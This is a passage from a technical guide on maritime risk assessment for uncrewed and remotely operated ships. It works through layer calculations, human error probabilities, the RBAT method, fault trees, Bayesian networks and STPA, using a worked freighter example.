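Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and *T* is the time between tests. For the backup sensor, which fails once in ten years and is tested annually, one unit gives 0.05. Two independent units give 0.0033. With a beta of 5%, the pair gives 0.0055, and shared causes account for nearly half of that. Adding more copies of the same sensor reduces the first term much more than the second, so at some point the money is better spent on a different kind of sensor.

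#### The general formula

Beta factors deal with hardware, but layers can also fail together because of fog, heavy traffic or a small boat that is hard to see by any means. The formula that holds in every case uses conditional probabilities:

accident frequency = *f* × P(layer 1 fails | initiating event) × P(layer 2 fails | initiating event and layer 1 has failed) × …

*f* is the frequency of the initiating event, and the vertical bar means "given that". For the freighter, the last factor is the chance that the other ship fails to avoid a collision when the lookout and the remote operator have both already failed. Bad visibility will be unusually common in these encounters.

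Suppose that one miss in ten happens in fog. The remote operator fails in 65% of the misses in fog and 15% of those in clear weather, and the other ship in 55% and 5%. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.1, so plain multiplication still gives 0.04 collisions a year. Calculating the two conditions separately gives a different answer:

- fog: 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.0715
- clear weather: 1.8 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0135

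The total is 0.085, more than twice the first figure, and 84% of the collisions happen in fog. An operational envelope that ruled out autonomous navigation in fog would therefore remove most of this risk. Dividing the initiating event by cause or condition in this way is usually easier than estimating a conditional probability directly.

People who work together do not make errors independently either. Chambers and Pearson describe a fuel depot study in which one operator read the tank gauge and a second checked the level by dipping the tank. The study gave each an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Chambers and Pearson object that colleagues at the same site influence each other and that a second check may hardly reduce the error. They recommend the dependency model in THERP, a human reliability method. Under its formula for "low" dependence, once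 the first person has failed, the second fails with probability (1 + 19 × 0.001) / 20, or about 0.05. The probability that both fail is then about 50 times the study's figure. Two remote operators who share a desk, a display and a supervisor probably warrant a higher level of dependence.

### Where human failure probabilities come from

Three methods supply most of the human error probabilities in such calculations. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) dates from 1964 and was later expanded into a handbook for nuclear power stations. The analyst breaks a task into steps, takes an error probability for each from tables, and allows for dependence between the steps. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, 1985) is quicker. The analyst picks a generic type of task, which has a set error probability, and multiplies that probability for each condition that makes errors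 more likely. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, also starts from a base rate and applies multipliers for factors such as available time, stress, training and fatigue.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give a version of SPAR-H that their consultancy has adapted for process plants. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.) It starts from a lowest possible error probability of 0.0008 and multiplies this by a factor for how often the person practises the response, counting both drills and real events. For someone who practises *n* times a year, the factor is:

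(250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1,000)²

One practice a year gives a factor of about 27 and an error probability of 0.022, if all other conditions are good. Days of 12 hours or more multiply this probability by 5, to 0.11, and more than four such shifts in a row multiply it by 10 instead, to 0.22. Bridges and colleagues give the operator no credit above 0.1, so the lone engine operator on the proposed container feeder, working 12-hour shifts, would lose the credit through fatigue alone. Monthly practice would lower the probability for more than four shifts in a row to about 0.05, which suggests that drills are an inexpensive way to improve reliability, provided the formula describes their effect correctly.

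Some multipliers go up to 20, and choosing between "nominal" and "poor" takes judgement, so two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of ten. Chambers and Pearson found worse problems in practice. Several depots claimed an operator error probability of 0.001, which HSE's human factors specialists regard as very low. Some analysts using HEART took the generic probability and left out the error-producing conditions, which made the result too optimistic. One engineer did not know where the company's figures came from, only that the company had always used them. Chambers and Pearson also point out that an operator's reliability can vary from hour to hour, so even a good long-term average may be wrong for a particular night.

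### How much credit a person gets for answering an alarm

HSE usually assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator who has to act on demand in a well-designed system. It regards 0.01 as the best achievable, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and response that are together credited with a risk reduction factor above 10 count as a safety instrumented system and must meet all the requirements for one. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others allowed a factor of up to 100.

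Bridges and colleagues accept a failure probability of 0.1 only if four conditions hold: the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, there are explicit criteria and instructions, one person can do it alone, and the operator can see whether the action is working. If any condition fails, an analyst has to calculate the probability or measure it in drills. They exclude novel faults from LOPA. They also cite older data from nuclear control rooms, which suggest a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. The *Dali*'s crew had about four minutes. A remote operator facing an unexpected traffic situation will often have less than 15 minutes and may have to agree on a manoeuvre with another ship, so an analyst cannot assume 0.1 by default.

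Drills can directly measure how often operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm. At three chemical companies, supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. Bridges and colleagues report 98 such drills on 12 alarms, and the operators responded correctly and in time in every one. If the drills were representative, zero failures in 98 supports a failure probability of about 0.03 or less with 95% confidence. This figure depends on pooling the alarms, because for a single alarm with only five drills, the same calculation supports only a failure probability of 0.45 or less. The drills also did not test whether operators would have noticed the alarm, which is most of a lookout's job, because the operators received a card.

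### Working backwards from a target

The calculation can also run in reverse, from a target frequency to the reliability that a replacement must have. The target may come from an authority's acceptance criteria or simply from the ship's present risk. Call it *t*. Rearranging the common cause formula gives the highest failure probability that the remote operator may have:

*p* = [*t* / (*m* × *q*) − *c*] / (1 − *c*)

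To match the original 0.01 collisions a year, the operator must fail no more than 5% of the time if none of the lookout's misses have a cause that also blinds the operator. If 1% of misses have such a cause, the limit falls to 4%. At 5% the operator must never fail, and above 5% even a perfect operator is not enough, so training and better displays cannot solve the problem. The owner then has to give the operator separate sensors, restrict the operational envelope or improve the lookout. If the operator still fails 20% of the time and 5% of misses have a cause that blinds both, the lookout would have to miss about 0.42 ships a year instead of 2.

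Even with no shared sensors, a remote operator with the process industry's usual failure probability of 0.1 would leave 0.02 collisions a year, twice the target. The target depends on the 0.05 assumed for the officer on watch, which needs evidence just as much as the operator's figure. If the officer actually failed 10% of the time, the ship already had 0.02 collisions a year, and an operator at 0.1 would be an equal replacement. An owner seeking approval therefore benefits from a high estimate of the officer's failure rate, and an assessor should closely examine any study that takes the remote operator's figure from recent drills and the officer's from an old table.

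### Testing how sensitive the result is

A simple test is to vary the least certain inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. For the freighter, with the miss rate and the other ship held constant, the collisions per year are:

| Remote operator's failure probability | No misses blind both | 1% blind both | 5% blind both | 10% blind both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
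| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.056 |

Shared sensors can double or triple the calculated residual risk when the operator is good but hardly change it when the operator is poor, so the case for separate sensors gets stronger as the operator improves.

If there are 1 to 4 misses a year, the operator fails with probability 0.1 to 0.4, 2% to 10% of misses also blind the operator, and the other ship fails with probability 0.05 to 0.2, the collision frequency could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.37 a year. Nobody should approve a ship on a figure with a 60-fold range. Comparing the remote operator with the watch is more useful, because the miss rate and the other ship's failure probability cancel out. Even if the watch's own failure probability could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.1, the remote operator leaves between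 1.2 and 18 times as many collisions. The two inputs cancel only if removing the crew changes neither of them. The other ship's failure probability could change if, for example, it called the freighter by radio and nobody answered.

In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) compared collision risk with an attended and an unattended bridge for B ZERO, a German project in which a cargo ship navigates itself for up to eight hours with its crew aboard but nobody on the bridge. They built 63 fault trees and fed the results into event trees that began with a blackout or a machinery failure. The combined collision probability was about 40% lower for the unattended bridge. For blackouts alone it was three times higher, because a blackout is a common cause failure that both disables the navigation system and keeps it from warning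 the crew in time.

Yildiz and colleagues then used Sobol's method, which divides the variation in a result among the inputs responsible for it. The inputs with the largest shares were whether another ship was on a collision course, whether the ship had to manoeuvre, and whether the human operator and the other ship manoeuvred. Among the parts of the B ZERO system, the handover to the human operator mattered most. They put the probability of a failed handover at 0.048 and that of human error at 0.023. They attribute the lower overall risk to the system acting as an extra barrier, since it calls the crew when it cannot handle a situation. However, it can do this only for difficulties it recognises, so it would not call anyone about a ship it had failed to detect. The 40% advantage is also small compared with the uncertainty in the human figures.

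### Can software have a failure probability?

Yildiz and colleagues estimated the probability of object detection failing at 0.000229, based, like their other software figures, on preliminary tests and expert opinion. Many software engineers would object to any such number, because software does not wear out and fail at random, as a pump does. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program normally does the same thing every time, so a fault is either present or absent and has no rate of its own.

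This is true of the program, but the situations a ship meets do vary at random. If some of them trigger the fault, then misses per year in a given trade can be measured, but doing so takes a lot of evidence. Supporting a failure probability of 0.000229 per trial with 95% confidence would take about 13,000 representative trials without a failure. Showing that a lookout misses no more than 0.09 ships a year would take about 34 ship-years without a miss, along with an independent record of what was there to be seen. A software update or a new route makes some of that evidence obsolete.

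According to HSE, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods and life-cycle measures for software at each safety integrity level (SIL), rather than a calculated failure rate. Following them gives good evidence of how carefully a team worked but no figure to multiply in a risk calculation, and the methods suit conventional code better than machine learning. The draft third edition, described on BSI's page *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, divides AI software into three technology classes according to how far existing safety methods can deal with it. The draft covers algorithms in class I, and those in class II if they also meet the requirements of a separate technical specification. For class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer running a class III object detector, even though no SIL exists for the detector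 itself. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026).

An assessor who finds neither approach convincing has two options within LOPA, besides rating the function qualitatively. If the same lookout software runs before and after the crew leaves, its miss rate cancels out of the comparison, so the assessor doesn't need to know it. If the software is new, the assessor can solve for the maximum allowable miss rate. For the freighter with a remote operator and shared sensors, that maximum is 0.42 missed ships a year. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about seven ship-years without a miss. Seven sister ships could provide this by sailing for a year with officers still on watch to record anything the software misses.

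## Rating each ship function with the European risk assessment tool

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) is meant for the design stage, before a ship has been built and seven ship-years of evidence can be collected. DNV, formerly DNV GL, developed it for EMSA between August 2020 and December 2024. EMSA wanted national administrations to use a common method to analyse and approve preliminary designs, because each could interpret the existing rules differently. An assessment team using RBAT divides the ship's operation into functions, works out how each could fail, and rates the risk as low, medium or high without estimating how often the failure happens.

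The MASS Code names RBAT among the methods an assessment may use but does not require it. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee* (2023) had proposed RBAT for the Code's section on risk assessment. Faivre's *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (2026) reports that an IMO working group agreed in June 2023 that it should not recommend any specific method.

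### Why RBAT leaves out the probability of failure

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps. *RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) calls this a random hardware failure and distinguishes it from systematic and systemic failures. A *systematic* failure comes from a mistake in somebody's work, such as an incomplete specification or a programming error. The mistake is usually present from the first day but stays hidden until particular circumstances expose it. A *systemic* failure happens without any component failing, for example because nobody specified a response to an unusual input or noticed that two systems depend on each other.

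Software failures are all systematic or systemic. A second copy of the system does not protect against them, because it has the same flaw. The European Commission argues that nobody can estimate the probability of software failures well, because too many combinations of inputs could trigger them for anyone to test. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that DNV therefore gave up the usual definition of risk as probability times consequence.

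This argument is strongest before the ship exists, because once the ship is operating, a miss rate recorded at sea would be good evidence. Kvinnesland and colleagues partly allow for this in step 17 of their method, where a team may argue for a better rating if it can document that a control function performs better than the default assumption.

### The 19 steps

| Part | Steps | What the team does |
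|---|---|---|
| Use of automation | 1–4 | Lists voyage phases and functions, who or what performs each, and what else each depends on |
| Hazard analysis | 5–10 | Identifies unsafe conditions and their causes, then rates exposure and severity |
| Mitigation analysis | 11–15 | Identifies safeguards, tests whether each one counts, and rates them together |
| Risk evaluation | 16–18 | Reads off the risk, considers exceptions, and tests changes in supervision |
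| Risk control | 19 | Records restrictions, assumptions and further measures |

Kvinnesland and colleagues illustrate the first steps with a ship that has to adjust its speed while manoeuvring in harbour. The propulsion and motion control system performs this action and depends on the autonomous navigation system and electrical power. Each action has only one "performing agent", which may be a person or software. If two agents seem to share an action, the team divides the action further.

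The team then applies eight guidewords to the action, such as "not provided", "too much/too little" and "stops too soon". For "not provided", the unsafe condition is that the ship fails to slow down. The causes fall into six categories: the three kinds of failure above, operator failures, environmental conditions and deliberate acts. That makes 48 combinations of guideword and cause for each function, so the team may merge those with the same outcome and safeguards, as long as it records that it considered every guideword.

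When examining one function, the team assumes that all the others work, including the power supply. It covers blackouts in separate scenarios under power generation.

#### Exposure and severity in the harbour example

A ship that fails to slow down has an accident only if there is something to hit. Kvinnesland and colleagues call the presence of another ship, a quay or shallow water an *enabling condition*. They rate exposure to it in three bands, adapted from a safety standard for road vehicles:

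| Exposure | Frequency | Or share of operating time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At most once in 100 missions | Under 1% |
| Medium | At most once in 10 missions | 1% to 10% |
| High | More than once in 10 missions | Over 10% |

The exposure band can depend on the period over which the team measures exposure. The 2025 method measures it over the phase of the voyage, whereas an earlier version used the whole year. Suppose a ship spends 2% of its operating time in a busy harbour and meets traffic nowhere else. Its exposure is medium over the year but high over the harbour phase, so the newer method is stricter.

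Severity has five levels. For harm to people, they are:

- negligible: a single minor injury;
- minor: one injury or several minor ones;
- significant: one serious injury or several injuries;
- severe: one death or several serious injuries;
- catastrophic: more than one death.

The team rates the worst credible outcome as if every safeguard had failed, but it does allow for operational restrictions such as speed limits. In the harbour example, the ship keeps below 5 knots:

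| Ship collides with | Exposure | Severity at 5 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Another ship | High | Significant |
| A sailing boat or rowing boat | Medium | Catastrophic |

Without the speed limit, a collision might sink the other ship with many people aboard. Kvinnesland and colleagues no longer expect deaths in that collision if the ship is limited to 5 knots. But an impact at that speed can still kill several people in a small boat, so the limit does not lower the severity of those collisions. Radar may also miss kayaks and similar craft, which leaves fewer ways of avoiding them. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for small craft, even though the ship meets them less often.

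A speed limit also helps only if the ship keeps to it. If the failure under study is in the speed control, which enforces the limit, the assessor should check whether the ship could exceed 5 knots.

### How much credit a safeguard gets

The team combines all the safeguards in a scenario into a single rating of effectiveness:

| Effectiveness | What must be in place |
|---|---|
| Low | Little or no built-in recovery |
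| Moderate | Built-in recovery from single random hardware failures, or from some systematic or systemic ones |
| Medium | At least one outside measure that works whatever the cause |
| High | At least two such measures |
| Very high | At least three |
| Extremely high | At least four |

Built-in recovery means the failing system detects its own fault, isolates it and recovers, for example by switching from a faulty controller to a spare. Its rating is Moderate at most, because the flaw that causes the failure can also disable the recovery. Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a program that overwrites some of the memory its own fault detection uses. Another program might use so much processor time that its fault checks run too late. Some faults raise no internal alarm, because the output is wrong but arrives on time and within the expected range.

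An outside measure therefore has to work even if the failed system raises no alarm. Someone or something else must detect the problem by analysing the data the system sends, comparing it with data from other systems, or observing what the ship does. A measure that relies on the failed system's own alarm counts as part of the built-in recovery.

#### Four tests for an outside measure

An outside measure has to pass four tests before the team may count it. The *Dali*'s blackout offers an illustration of how a measure can fail each one:

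| Test | What the team asks | On the *Dali* |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Can it prevent this accident? | The bow thruster had no useful effect above 5 knots |
| Integrity | Is it available and in working order? | The nearest responding tug was 16 minutes away |
| Robustness | Will it still work after the failure has occurred? | The rudder was less effective once the propeller stopped |
| Independence | Can it work without anything that has already failed? | The steering pumps used the power supply that had failed |

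These tests resemble those in the process industry standard IEC 61511, but they include robustness instead of the IEC 61511 requirement that a measure allow regular checks. A careful assessor would ask for both. If a person has to act, the team must also judge whether that person can detect the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out.

Independence is the hardest test to apply. Two identical controllers may protect against a broken circuit board, but they will react the same way to an input that nobody foresaw. Two satellite receivers from different manufacturers may share a weakness if both makers worked from similar requirements. Checking satellite positions against an inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the ship's motion, is safer because the two work on different principles.

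Each measure must also be able to handle the original failure. Suppose a ship holding its position under computer control suddenly drives off under full thrust, and the first measure is for an operator to take manual control of the thrusters. When assessing the second measure, the team must assume that manual control had no effect and that the ship is still driving off. It may not assume that manual control worked for a while and allowed more time to respond.

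A measure gets credit only if it passes every test, and the team records the reason for any failure. Early in a design, the team often has to assume that a measure passes. It then records the assumption as a safety requirement that someone must verify later.

### From the three ratings to a risk level

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022) gives a matrix that applies when exposure is above 10%. Here each row is a level of severity, each column is a level of effectiveness, and the cells show the risk:

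| Severity | Low | Moderate | Medium | High | Very high | Extremely high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Minor | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Significant | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Severe | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost, and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A low risk needs no further reduction.

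The 2025 method has a separate matrix for each exposure band. Under the 2022 rule, exposure below 10% reduces the required effectiveness by one level, and exposure below 1% reduces it by two. An assessor can therefore approximate the other two matrices by reading one or two columns further to the right. The next table, derived this way, shows the lowest effectiveness that avoids a high risk. It is useful for quick design checks, but a formal assessment should use the three published matrices.

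| Severity | Exposure over 10% | Exposure 1% to 10% | Exposure under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low |
| Minor | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Significant | Medium (one measure) | Moderate | Low |
| Severe | High (two measures) | Medium (one measure) | Moderate |
| Catastrophic | Very high (three measures) | High (two measures) | Medium (one measure) |

In the harbour, one outside measure is enough to avoid a high risk from a collision with another ship. Without the speed limit, that collision would be catastrophic and three measures would be needed. A collision with a rowing boat requires two measures with or without the limit.

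#### The probabilities behind the matrix

EMSA also provides a conventional risk matrix for failures that do not involve software. Its rows are yearly probabilities that fall by a factor of ten per row, from once a year or more to less than once in 10,000 years. Its 30 ratings are the same, level for level, as those in the effectiveness matrix.

This suggests that one level of effectiveness represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk, and that each outside measure is assumed to have a failure probability of about 0.1. Kvinnesland and colleagues say they based the credit of one level per measure on the IEC 61511 scheme for functions that are seldom needed. They allow two levels for an emergency stop if its maker can demonstrate a sufficiently high performance level under a machinery safety standard. The ratings therefore depend on assumed probabilities, even though the team never has to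 enter any.

One of these assumptions concerns the failure that starts the scenario. RBAT has no separate input for how often this failure occurs, and the top row of the conventional matrix covers everything that happens once a year or more. So a lookout that misses 200 ships a year would get the same rating as one that misses two.

### Active and passive supervision

Kvinnesland and colleagues treat active and passive supervision as responsibilities that the owner assigns to a person. An active supervisor has to watch the whole time the function is running and decides independently when to step in. A passive supervisor has to stay close enough to respond to an alert. An operator who waits for an alarm is a passive supervisor, even if they then make every decision.

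Active supervision suits situations that leave little time, because the operator already knows what has been happening, while a passive supervisor first has to find out. The owner must also write the chosen role into job descriptions and procedures, so a team cannot credit active supervision just because someone is usually at the screen.

One person can take part in several measures in the same scenario, but the team may count only as many measures as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. For example, an operator might be able to hold the ship in position, steer it by joystick or shut down its thrusters. If the only sign of danger is a shape on one camera feed, these three responses count as one measure, because an operator who overlooks the shape will use none of them. The operator's own comparison of camera, radar and chart also counts only once per scenario.

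The limit matters less when the problem is obvious. If the ship loses all position data, several systems will show the loss, and the difficulty is keeping control. The team may then count several responses by the same person, as long as the responses do not depend on each other or on the lost data.

When supervision changes from active to passive, the operator no longer detects danger through their own observation. According to Kvinnesland and colleagues, this lowers the effectiveness by one level in many scenarios.

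### Removing the active supervisor from one scenario

In one of their worked examples, the ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground on an arbitrary course. The navigation system can recognise an invalid plan and hold the ship in position, which they treat as built-in recovery. They then consider three outside measures:

| Outside measure | Counts with active supervision | Counts with passive supervision |
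|---|---|---|
| The collision and grounding avoidance system prompts the navigation system to turn away or hold position | Yes | Yes |
| The remote operator sees the danger on camera, radar or chart and acts | Yes | No |
| The electronic chart raises a grounding alarm, and the operator acts or the navigation system holds position after a time limit | No | No |
| **Effectiveness** | **High** | **Medium** |

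The "passive" column follows from their rules and is not part of the published example. They give no credit for the chart alarm because one cause might defeat both the alarm and the avoidance system. The first measure also assumes that the voyage planning system is separate from the navigation system, so that an error in one cannot spread to the other.

With an active supervisor, two measures count, and Kvinnesland and colleagues rate the risk as medium. That matches the matrix if, for example, the grounding could kill one person and the ship is near shallow water more than 10% of the time. With a passive supervisor, only one measure counts, and on the same assumptions the risk rises to high, so the owner could not operate the ship this way.

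The designers might solve this by showing that the chart alarm is independent of the avoidance system, since a passive supervisor can respond to an alarm. They might also choose a route that keeps the ship away from shallow water for more than 90% of the phase, which would bring the risk back to medium.

If the worst outcome were several injuries and no deaths, the risk would be medium both before and after the change, even though the ship would have lost one of its two outside measures. A team assessing the removal of a person should therefore compare the lists of measures as well as the final ratings.

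### When two ships need the same operator

A measure that depends on active supervision is valid only while the operator has attention to give. In step 18, the team changes the supervision arrangements and checks which measures still count. Kvinnesland and colleagues use three examples in which one operator is responsible for two ships:

- Both ships enter or leave port at the same time, and both need active supervision there. One person will have difficulty following the two, so the measures that depend on active supervision may no longer count.
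- The ships follow the same plan at different times, so only one needs active supervision at any moment. The measures still count.
- Both ships have passive supervision throughout. There is no conflict, but only because no measure depends on active supervision.

The second arrangement depends on the timetable, because if one ship is delayed, the two may arrive together, as in the first arrangement. An operational restriction that keeps their arrivals apart and specifies which ship waits would be sensible.

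An incident can have the same effect as a delay. Suppose two operators each watch two ships, and one ship then needs its operator's full attention. The other operator cannot actively supervise the remaining three as planned, so the team has to rate those ships again without the measures they have lost. RBAT does not model several ships directly, so the team has to identify such combinations itself. Tests with operators are needed to establish how many ships one person can handle.

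Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, regard it as a key feature of RBAT that it explicitly treats the remote operations centre as a supervisor. A team can use RBAT to identify when the centre must intervene and what information it needs to do so. But the researchers observe that existing approaches assess the centre as part of the ship. They propose a database of hazards for a generic centre, so that assessors can reuse earlier work when a centre is paired with another ship.

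### Trials of the tool and its limits

DNV first tried RBAT on three unbuilt ship concepts: a fleet of three uncrewed coastal cargo ships, a fleet of ten small uncrewed passenger ferries in Oslo, and a group of three car and passenger ferries with a crewed bridge, remotely controlled machinery and software that advised the navigators. DNV's own specialists rated the concepts in workshops. EMSA reports that the method identified the main challenges of such ships, but that DNV had to adjust it to distinguish better between levels of risk. Deciding whether safeguards were independent took considerable effort.

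Later tests and real projects led to further changes, which Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) summarise in *RBAT Part 3*. The mitigation analysis proved the most difficult part, so DNV added much more guidance on it. Assessors used to state for each scenario whether the failure would raise an alarm. They now have to assume that it might not, so they can no longer improve a rating with an optimistic guess. Hoem and Kvinnesland also found that the ready-made lists of functions and voyage phases saved time.

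These trials are evidence that people can use the method and that it reveals gaps in a design. A workshop in which the developer's own staff rate imaginary ships cannot show whether another team would reach the same ratings or whether ships with better ratings have fewer accidents.

Agreement between teams is a concern because the ratings depend so much on judgement. A measure counts if the users are confident that it passes the tests, and two experienced teams could easily disagree about whether a remote operator does. In the voyage plan example, the risk is medium or high depending on whether the operator is counted.

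Because the answer is yes or no, RBAT also treats an officer on watch and a remote operator as equal if both pass the tests, even if one fails more often. In the freighter calculation, the officer failed 5% of the time and the remote operator 20%, so collisions were four times as frequent with the remote operator.

The rating can even stay the same when a safeguard is removed. Suppose the freighter's software fails to detect a fishing boat with several people aboard, and such boats are nearby 5% of the time. The outcome is catastrophic, and built-in recovery does not help because the software has not detected anything wrong. The derived table gives a high risk both when an officer looking out of the window is the only outside measure and when there is no officer, although removing the watch made collisions with other ships 20 times as frequent in the earlier calculation.

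How a team divides the ship into functions can also change the result. A broadly defined function takes the rating of its most critical part, and a more detailed analysis may reveal independent safeguards inside it. Dividing a function can therefore improve the team's knowledge of it, but a team that dislikes a rating also has a reason to keep dividing until the rating improves. A reviewer should ask which ratings changed after a function was divided and why.

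Many scenarios are rated medium risk because ships have few independent safeguards. For these scenarios, Kvinnesland and colleagues tell the team to compare the unsafe condition with the same condition on a ship with a normal crew. If the two cases are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. To compare them properly, the team needs the inventory of what the crew did and some estimate of how reliably they did it.

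## Choosing between fault trees, Bayesian networks and control-structure analysis

An assessor who wants to compare a ship with and without its normal crew needs a model that can describe both cases. A layer calculation follows one path to an accident, and RBAT counts the safeguards along it. Neither covers in much detail why a safeguard fails or how a person and a program might interfere with each other. Fault trees, Bayesian networks and control-structure analysis go further into these questions.

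| Method | What the assessor puts in | What comes out | Effects of removing a person that it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and event trees | Failures, how they combine, and a probability for each | Frequency of each outcome, and the combinations of failures that lead to it | Safeguards that disappear from one or more branches | Accidents in which nothing has failed |
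| Bayesian network | Conditions and events, the links between them, and conditional probabilities | Probability of any event, given whatever is known | Workload, fatigue or weather that affects several tasks at once | Loops of action and feedback |
| System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Hazards, and a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback | Unsafe control actions, their causes, and safety requirements | Lost feedback, and confusion over who is in control | How likely any of it is |

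### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, through a series of yes-or-no branches, to the possible outcomes.

Suppose the freighter has a blackout while approaching a port. In the fault tree for "power stays off", an AND gate joins two failures: the automatic changeover does not work (probability 0.05), and the engineer does not restore power by hand in time (0.2). The probability that power stays off is therefore 0.01 with the engineer and 0.05 without.

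The tree is useful even without these numbers because it shows each *minimal cut set*, a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the unwanted event. The cut set here contains two failures with the engineer aboard but only one without, which makes the automatic changeover a single point of failure.

The event tree then follows the blackout to its end. These figures are again illustrative:

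| Step | With crew | Without crew |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts in port approaches per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power stays off | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Anchor does not stop the ship | 0.3 | 1 (nobody can release it) |
| No tug is close enough | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Groundings per year** | **0.00075** | **0.0125** |

Removing the crew makes groundings about 17 times as frequent, because it changes two branches of the fault tree. A remotely operated anchor release that worked as well as the bosun would reduce the increase to a factor of five. But if the release draws its power from the switchboard that has failed, it will fail too. The assessor will see this only by entering the switchboard failure as the same event in both places.

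### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The earlier calculation in which fog hampered both the remote operator and the other ship was a small Bayesian network.

Suppose a second ship occupies the remote operator 20% of the time. The operator misses half of the freighter's alerts during those periods and 10% otherwise. The overall probability of missing an alert is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

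An analyst can also use the network to reason from a failure to its likely cause. If the operator has missed an alert, the probability that the second ship was the distraction is 0.1 / 0.18, or about 56%. An owner who measured the operator's reliability in drills with only one ship would find a failure probability of 0.1, little more than half the true figure of 0.18.

The probability tables in a Bayesian network grow quickly. An effect with five causes, each of which can be low, medium or high, needs probabilities for 243 combinations, and for a new type of ship most of those probabilities will come from expert judgement. The network's arrows also cannot form a loop, so the assessor has to repeat the network for each moment to show an operator correcting the software, the software reacting and the operator correcting it again.

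### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every component works as intended. The assessor lists the hazards and draws the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what carries them out, and what feedback returns. The assessor then examines each command for four ways it could be unsafe, looks for causes, and writes requirements to prevent them.

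On the freighter, one such command is the remote operator taking over the steering from the navigation software:

| How the takeover can be unsafe | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The software steers on towards a boat it has missed | The camera picture has frozen but looks live |
| It happens when it does harm | The operator interrupts an avoiding turn and steers back towards the boat | The display does not show that the turn is deliberate |
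| It happens too late | The boat is already too close to avoid | The operator was dealing with another ship |
| It ends too soon | The software resumes its old course before the boat is clear | The operator assumes that the software has seen the boat |

On the crewed freighter, the officer could look out of the window and feel the ship turn. Drawing the control structure for both versions of the ship shows the loss of this feedback, the new data link and the second controller. A requirement from the first row might be that the display shows how old the picture is.

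STPA gives no probabilities, so it can leave a team with a long, unranked list of findings. Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2021) point out in *A novel risk assessment process* that STPA also needs a list of hazards to start from but includes no systematic way to find them.

### Attended and unattended bridges

The B ZERO study compared an attended bridge with an unattended one, with the crew still aboard, and covered only the open sea. Yildiz and colleagues assumed that accidents would be equally severe in both cases because the ship, its fuel and the number of people aboard do not change. The results therefore apply to taking the officer off the bridge and cannot be used to justify taking the engineers off the ship.

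Yildiz and colleagues took the trees for the attended bridge from Jensen's 2015 master's thesis on unmanned bulk carriers, then built matching ones for the unattended bridge. The new collision tree has separate branches for the lookout software, the collision-avoidance software, the ship's controller and the handover to a person, all before the person has to act.

The software figures came from tests and expert opinion, and the other figures came mostly from published sources. For example, the figures for watchkeepers who were asleep, drunk or distracted came from a 1993 study of collisions with offshore platforms, those for pumps from an offshore industry reliability handbook, and those for broken fuel pipes from a 1987 study of nuclear reactor piping.

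| Accident and starting event | Probability with an officer on the bridge (per million) | Probability with nobody on the bridge (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, blackout | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Collision, machinery failure | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| Foundering, blackout | 3,160 | 379 |
| Foundering, machinery failure | 4,790 | 378 |

Yildiz and colleagues describe the risks of collision and foundering as an order of magnitude lower on the unattended bridge, except for collisions after a blackout. This is correct for foundering, but the total collision risk is only about 40% lower.

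The foundering result is also somewhat doubtful. The event tree multiplies fixed probabilities as if the failures were independent, so the real advantage is smaller if the same storm causes software errors and delays the crew in reaching the bridge. The figures also imply that the attended ship is about 6,500 times as likely to founder as to collide, which is hard to believe even for the open sea. The comparison between the two bridges may still be informative, but the absolute probabilities are too doubtful to use.

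### Manual, remote and autonomous control

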